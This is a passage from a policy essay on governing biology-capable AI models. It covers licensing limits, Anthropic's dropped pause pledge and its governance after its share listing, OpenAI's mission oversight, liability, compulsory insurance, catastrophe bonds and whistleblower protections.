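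A regulator without enough experts could be slow and ineffective. The American government's testing centre is poorly funded, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Licence fees could pay for specialists, and the agency could borrow biologists from national laboratories, but the best AI specialists might still prefer to work for the companies. The regulator should therefore publish its reasons for each decision, with dangerous details removed, so that independent scientists can spot its mistakes.

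No national licence can control models that are already public or come from abroad. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. American companies also build on foreign models. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cites the coding start-up Cursor, which further trained a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on its own data. A licensing law could cover what an American company did with such a model but could not stop someone from downloading the original and running it at home.

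Better design, such as agreements with other countries that have leading developers, could reduce this problem only slightly. Licensing would therefore protect the public mainly as long as the licensed models could do dangerous things that freely available ones could not. If open models caught up within a year, a strict licence for GPT-Rosalind would inconvenience Larkfield but do little to stop an attacker. Governments would have that year to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, but Panjabi notes that the Senate bill to require screening has not moved since January.

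## What makes a company keep its promises

Until a licensing law exists, most of the safeguards around GPT-Rosalind and Mythos will last only as long as OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep them. The safeguards cost money every year, in reviewers' salaries, delayed releases and lost customers, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. A company that supports them today might have different managers in three years, or a competitor that has dropped its own.

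Economists call a promise a credible commitment when whoever made it will still find it worth keeping later, usually because breaking it would leave them worse off. For a company's promise to meet that test, outsiders have to be able to detect a breach, and the company has to lose something by it. Suppose OpenAI promised to recheck every GPT-Rosalind customer once a year, at a cost of $2 million. If it kept the results to itself, it could skip the rechecks without outsiders knowing. But if an auditor counted the rechecks, and OpenAI had signed a contract to pay $10 million for any year it missed, it would do them even if its managers had lost interest in safety.

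### The pause pledge

Anthropic tried to bind itself in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic board member compared the old approach to Ulysses being tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

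Anthropic (2026) explained the change, using biology as its example of what had gone wrong. The company's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade them. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and pointed out that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as preventing theft by a leading state that had made it a top priority. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

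The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. METR's critical reviews suggest the reports are useful, though they cannot replace a promise to stop.

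Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change, gave reasons, and kept its existing protections against biological misuse. But a pledge is weak if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it starts to look burdensome. Withdrawing this one publicly damaged Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but the company paid no fine and gave no refunds. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times.

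California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company that wanted people to believe its pledge could promise a year's notice before weakening it, write it into contracts with large customers, or give someone else the power to block any weakening.

### Guardians of the mission

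Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies that might hold them to their promises. Each company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. If a board held back a dangerous biology model, it could defend that decision in court despite the lost sales. But as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges, this legal form only permits directors to consider the public. Stockholders still hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and someone who caught a disease because a company carelessly released a model would have none of these rights.

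Each company therefore added a separate body to guard its mission.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of the company's seven | All of them |
| Power over particular decisions | Advance notice of certain major actions | Veto over major transactions and, through a committee, over safety and security matters |
| Whether investors can remove it | A large enough majority could before the stock listing | No |

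OpenAI's guardians have the stronger powers on paper. Their predecessors, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, used theirs in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days the board took Altman back, and the directors who had fired him came under pressure to step down.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares this with the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, and the following year it gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter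 conclude that such guardians can harm investors and still achieve the opposite of what they intended.

Their evidence comes from two companies, and firing a popular chief executive is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Few employees would threaten to resign if OpenAI's safety committee delayed one biology model by three months. The power to delay a model is narrower and easier to use, but there is no public sign that the committee has ever stopped a launch. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so any decision to overrule that board would be made mostly by its own members.

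Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested. The company's trustees own no shares in it and elect their own successors, so they have no financial reason to favour a launch. The current four are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. One of the directors the trust chose, Vas Narasimhan, has led the drug company Novartis. He will understand what a biology model can do for medicine, but he comes from an industry that wants easier access to such models.

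The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. So for at least four months, the trust's directors held three of the six filled board seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust does not have to make public filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it objected when the company dropped the pause pledge.

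### What the stock listing changed

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the proceeds at more than $81 billion and the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion. Before the sale, Anthropic created one special share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys, and lets its holder choose who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control.

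Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders have almost no say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' majority lapses only if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days.

Anthropic's plan to give its founders supervoting power was meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This could help safety, because the founders could ignore a group of investment funds that demanded Anthropic sell virology help to everyone. But they could also ignore a pension fund that wanted stricter vetting.

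The listing may also have changed who can overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter had praised Anthropic's earlier design because a large majority of stockholders could dismiss the guardians. They called this power a kill switch and expected it to discourage rash decisions. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as allowing the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, to overrule it with the employees' support.

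Commercial pressure comes from a company's spending commitments as well as from its shareholders' votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales removes any immediate problem, but after that it has to keep growing very quickly to pay its suppliers. This would be true even if a founder had complete voting control.

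The listing does make it riskier for Anthropic to mislead people about its safeguards, because investors can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise it. A false claim about vetting is therefore more expensive in a prospectus than in a blog post. This makes it significant that the filing contains no promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from this omission that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

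### The November statement and the resignations

The day before the shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches and campaigns on AI risks, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among them, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who helped build it.

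The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond its competitors, although some signatories have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf's company Hugging Face, for example, distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. The statement is about self-improving AI and presents no evidence on biology. It is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but its claim that the company did so "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change and publishes marked-up copies of later revisions.

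Employees know more than most signatories, and criticizing a company by resigning costs them more than signing a statement would, because they give up their salary and any shares they haven't yet earned. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

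David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The departure doesn't show that any particular figure in the reports was wrong, but it would be a good reason for an auditor to interview Robinson.

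On 8 October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many left, the companies would find it harder to recruit, but they would also have fewer people willing to object when a sales manager wanted to skip a check.

### Restraint that also sells

Anthropic's best evidence of good faith is that it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 at launch and still blocks professional biology, even though many scientists would have paid for that help. But blocking a feature for the public makes the version that includes it more valuable, and when Anthropic announced in August that it was relaxing the block, it also promised to open trusted access for researchers.

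When a company restricts its models' biological capabilities, the strength of that evidence of good faith depends on how likely a company that cared only about revenue would be to do the same. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic puts safety before revenue and that it does not, and that a company that put safety first would restrict these capabilities 90% of the time. If a company that cared only about revenue would do so 10% of the time, seeing the restriction should raise the person's confidence in Anthropic from 50% to 90%. But if the revenue-minded company would do so 60% of the time, because it could sell the restricted version, confidence should rise only to 60%. The restriction can protect the public equally well whatever the motive, as long as the motive lasts.

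A sacrifice is more informative when it gives the company nothing to sell. The rule that Anthropic must keep Fable conversations for 30 days comes close to this, because it drove customers away. Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter. The rule counts in Anthropic's favour, though less so since the company began making exceptions. Outsiders could learn more if Anthropic and OpenAI published how much revenue they had turned down from applicants who failed vetting.

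### Paying for a disaster

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if its managers care only about money. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October 2026, starts from this idea and explains why it is hard to apply to biology. Several organisations may contribute to one accident. If Larkfield's modified virus escaped, OpenAI would have supplied the model, another firm the DNA, and Larkfield the laboratory. Each would have known something the others did not. The virus could also spread to countries where none of them does business, and nobody knows which courts would hear the case or whose insurance would pay.

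Victims would have to show that the model made a difference, which is again the question of uplift. The best evidence would be the conversations with the model, but these might no longer exist if the customer had zero data retention. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that researchers have paid far more attention to preventing harm from AI than to compensating victims afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders.

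Courts have begun to consider narrower cases. NTI mentions a January 2026 settlement by Character.AI and Google over a teenager's death, and a case brought by British Columbia in September, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police about threats on its platform before a mass shooting. A ruling against OpenAI would give developers a stronger reason to report dangerous users. It might also tempt them to monitor less, to avoid finding threats they would then have to report. A law could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

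The threat of damages deters small companies least. Suppose a disaster costs $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $1 billion. Even if the company hands over everything it owns, it pays only 0.01% of the damage. Suppose also that better vetting would cost the company $5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in 10,000. On average, the vetting would save the world $1 billion a year but save the company only $100,000 a year in damages, so a company that cared only about money would not do it.

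Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Anthropic, at its initial value of $1.5 trillion, has far more to lose than a start-up, so the prospect of ruin should make it more careful. But most of that value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster, so the victims would receive much less than 15% of their losses.

### Compulsory insurance

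A government could require every developer of a dangerous biology model to buy insurance. The insurer would then want to know how well the company vets its customers, and could charge less if the vetting was good. If a policy covered $5 billion and the insurer estimated the yearly chance of a claim at one in 1,000, the yearly premium would have to be at least $5 million. If good vetting reduced the chance to one in 5,000, the premium could fall to $1 million, and the company could spend the savings on reviewers.

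Insurers have influenced safety in this way before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that fire insurers founded the association that writes many American fire codes. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes small AI companies that buy insurance to win business customers and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. An insurer that might lose billions also has more reason to scrutinize an audit than most readers have to scrutinize a system card.

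But fire insurers can use records of thousands of fires, and no such records exist for pandemics caused by AI. The one-in-1,000 figure above is invented, and a real insurer would have little evidence for a better one. Transformer considers good risk models the main thing missing. An insurer that cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones might charge them all the same, which would remove the reward for being careful. A LawAI post by an employee of a company that insures AI says insurers' checks might become box-ticking.

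The size of the loss is an even harder problem. A $5 billion policy would cover 0.05% of a $10 trillion disaster. Requiring full cover would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide it. The United States requires each nuclear plant to carry its own insurance, and all operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. A similar fund for AI companies would give each of them a reason to complain about a careless competitor, but it would still leave most victims of a pandemic without compensation.

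AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover more of the gap. Investors would put up money in return for high interest, and lose it if a defined disaster occurred. The interest they demanded from each company would be a public estimate of its risk. A biological disaster would be difficult to define in a bond. Ten years after the anthrax letters, scientists were still unsure where the spores had come from, and investors would dispute the origin of a new virus for at least as long. Bonds and insurance would probably work better for smaller events that are easier to verify, such as a theft of model weights or a laboratory accident with a known cause. Preventing those would also prevent some of the worst disasters.

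### Whistleblowers

Damages, audits and licences all depend on somebody discovering what a company has done, and an employee will often know first. Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI rejects an applicant for GPT-Rosalind, but a sales manager overrules the decision and the applicant gets access. The reviewer could complain to a manager, but might reasonably fear being fired. Several laws offer employees in this position some protection.

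| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders, or breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
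| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |

Under SB 53, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update anyone who uses it on the investigation. But the law defines who is covered narrowly. It might include the reviewer, whose job is to keep out dangerous customers, but probably not a salesperson who saw the same emails or a contractor who noticed that the biological weapons filters were off. Approving one customer, however carelessly, may also fall short of a "specific and substantial danger". The reviewer would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised in its published framework to follow the vetting team's decisions, because breaking that promise could itself violate the law.

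Anthropic's employees gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company listed its shares. An employee who believed the company had lied to investors about its safeguards could tell the SEC, which pays informants a share of large penalties. But an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate but accurately described would have nothing to report under that law.

Agreements that employees have signed may also discourage them from speaking up. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their vested shares unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, and federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer for that purpose. But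 an employee who would need a lawyer to find out whether an agreement is enforceable may decide to keep quiet.

The need for secrecy about biology makes it harder for employees to report a broken promise. To prove that a classifier misses dangerous questions, an employee might have to hand over the questions, along with answers that could help someone make a weapon. Sending these to a journalist would be reckless, and an employee acting in good faith might break export control law by sending them to a colleague abroad. Staff in a state attorney general's office may lack both the security clearance to see them and the knowledge of biology to judge them. A company could also use the danger as an excuse to discipline an employee for embarrassing it.

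Governments could solve much of this by naming one office that employs virologists, has secure computers and accepts reports from anyone who works for or with a developer, including contractors. A person making a report would need an honest and reasonable concern about a biological danger, but not proof that anyone had broken a law. The office could then request the company's logs, so the person would never have to copy a dangerous file.
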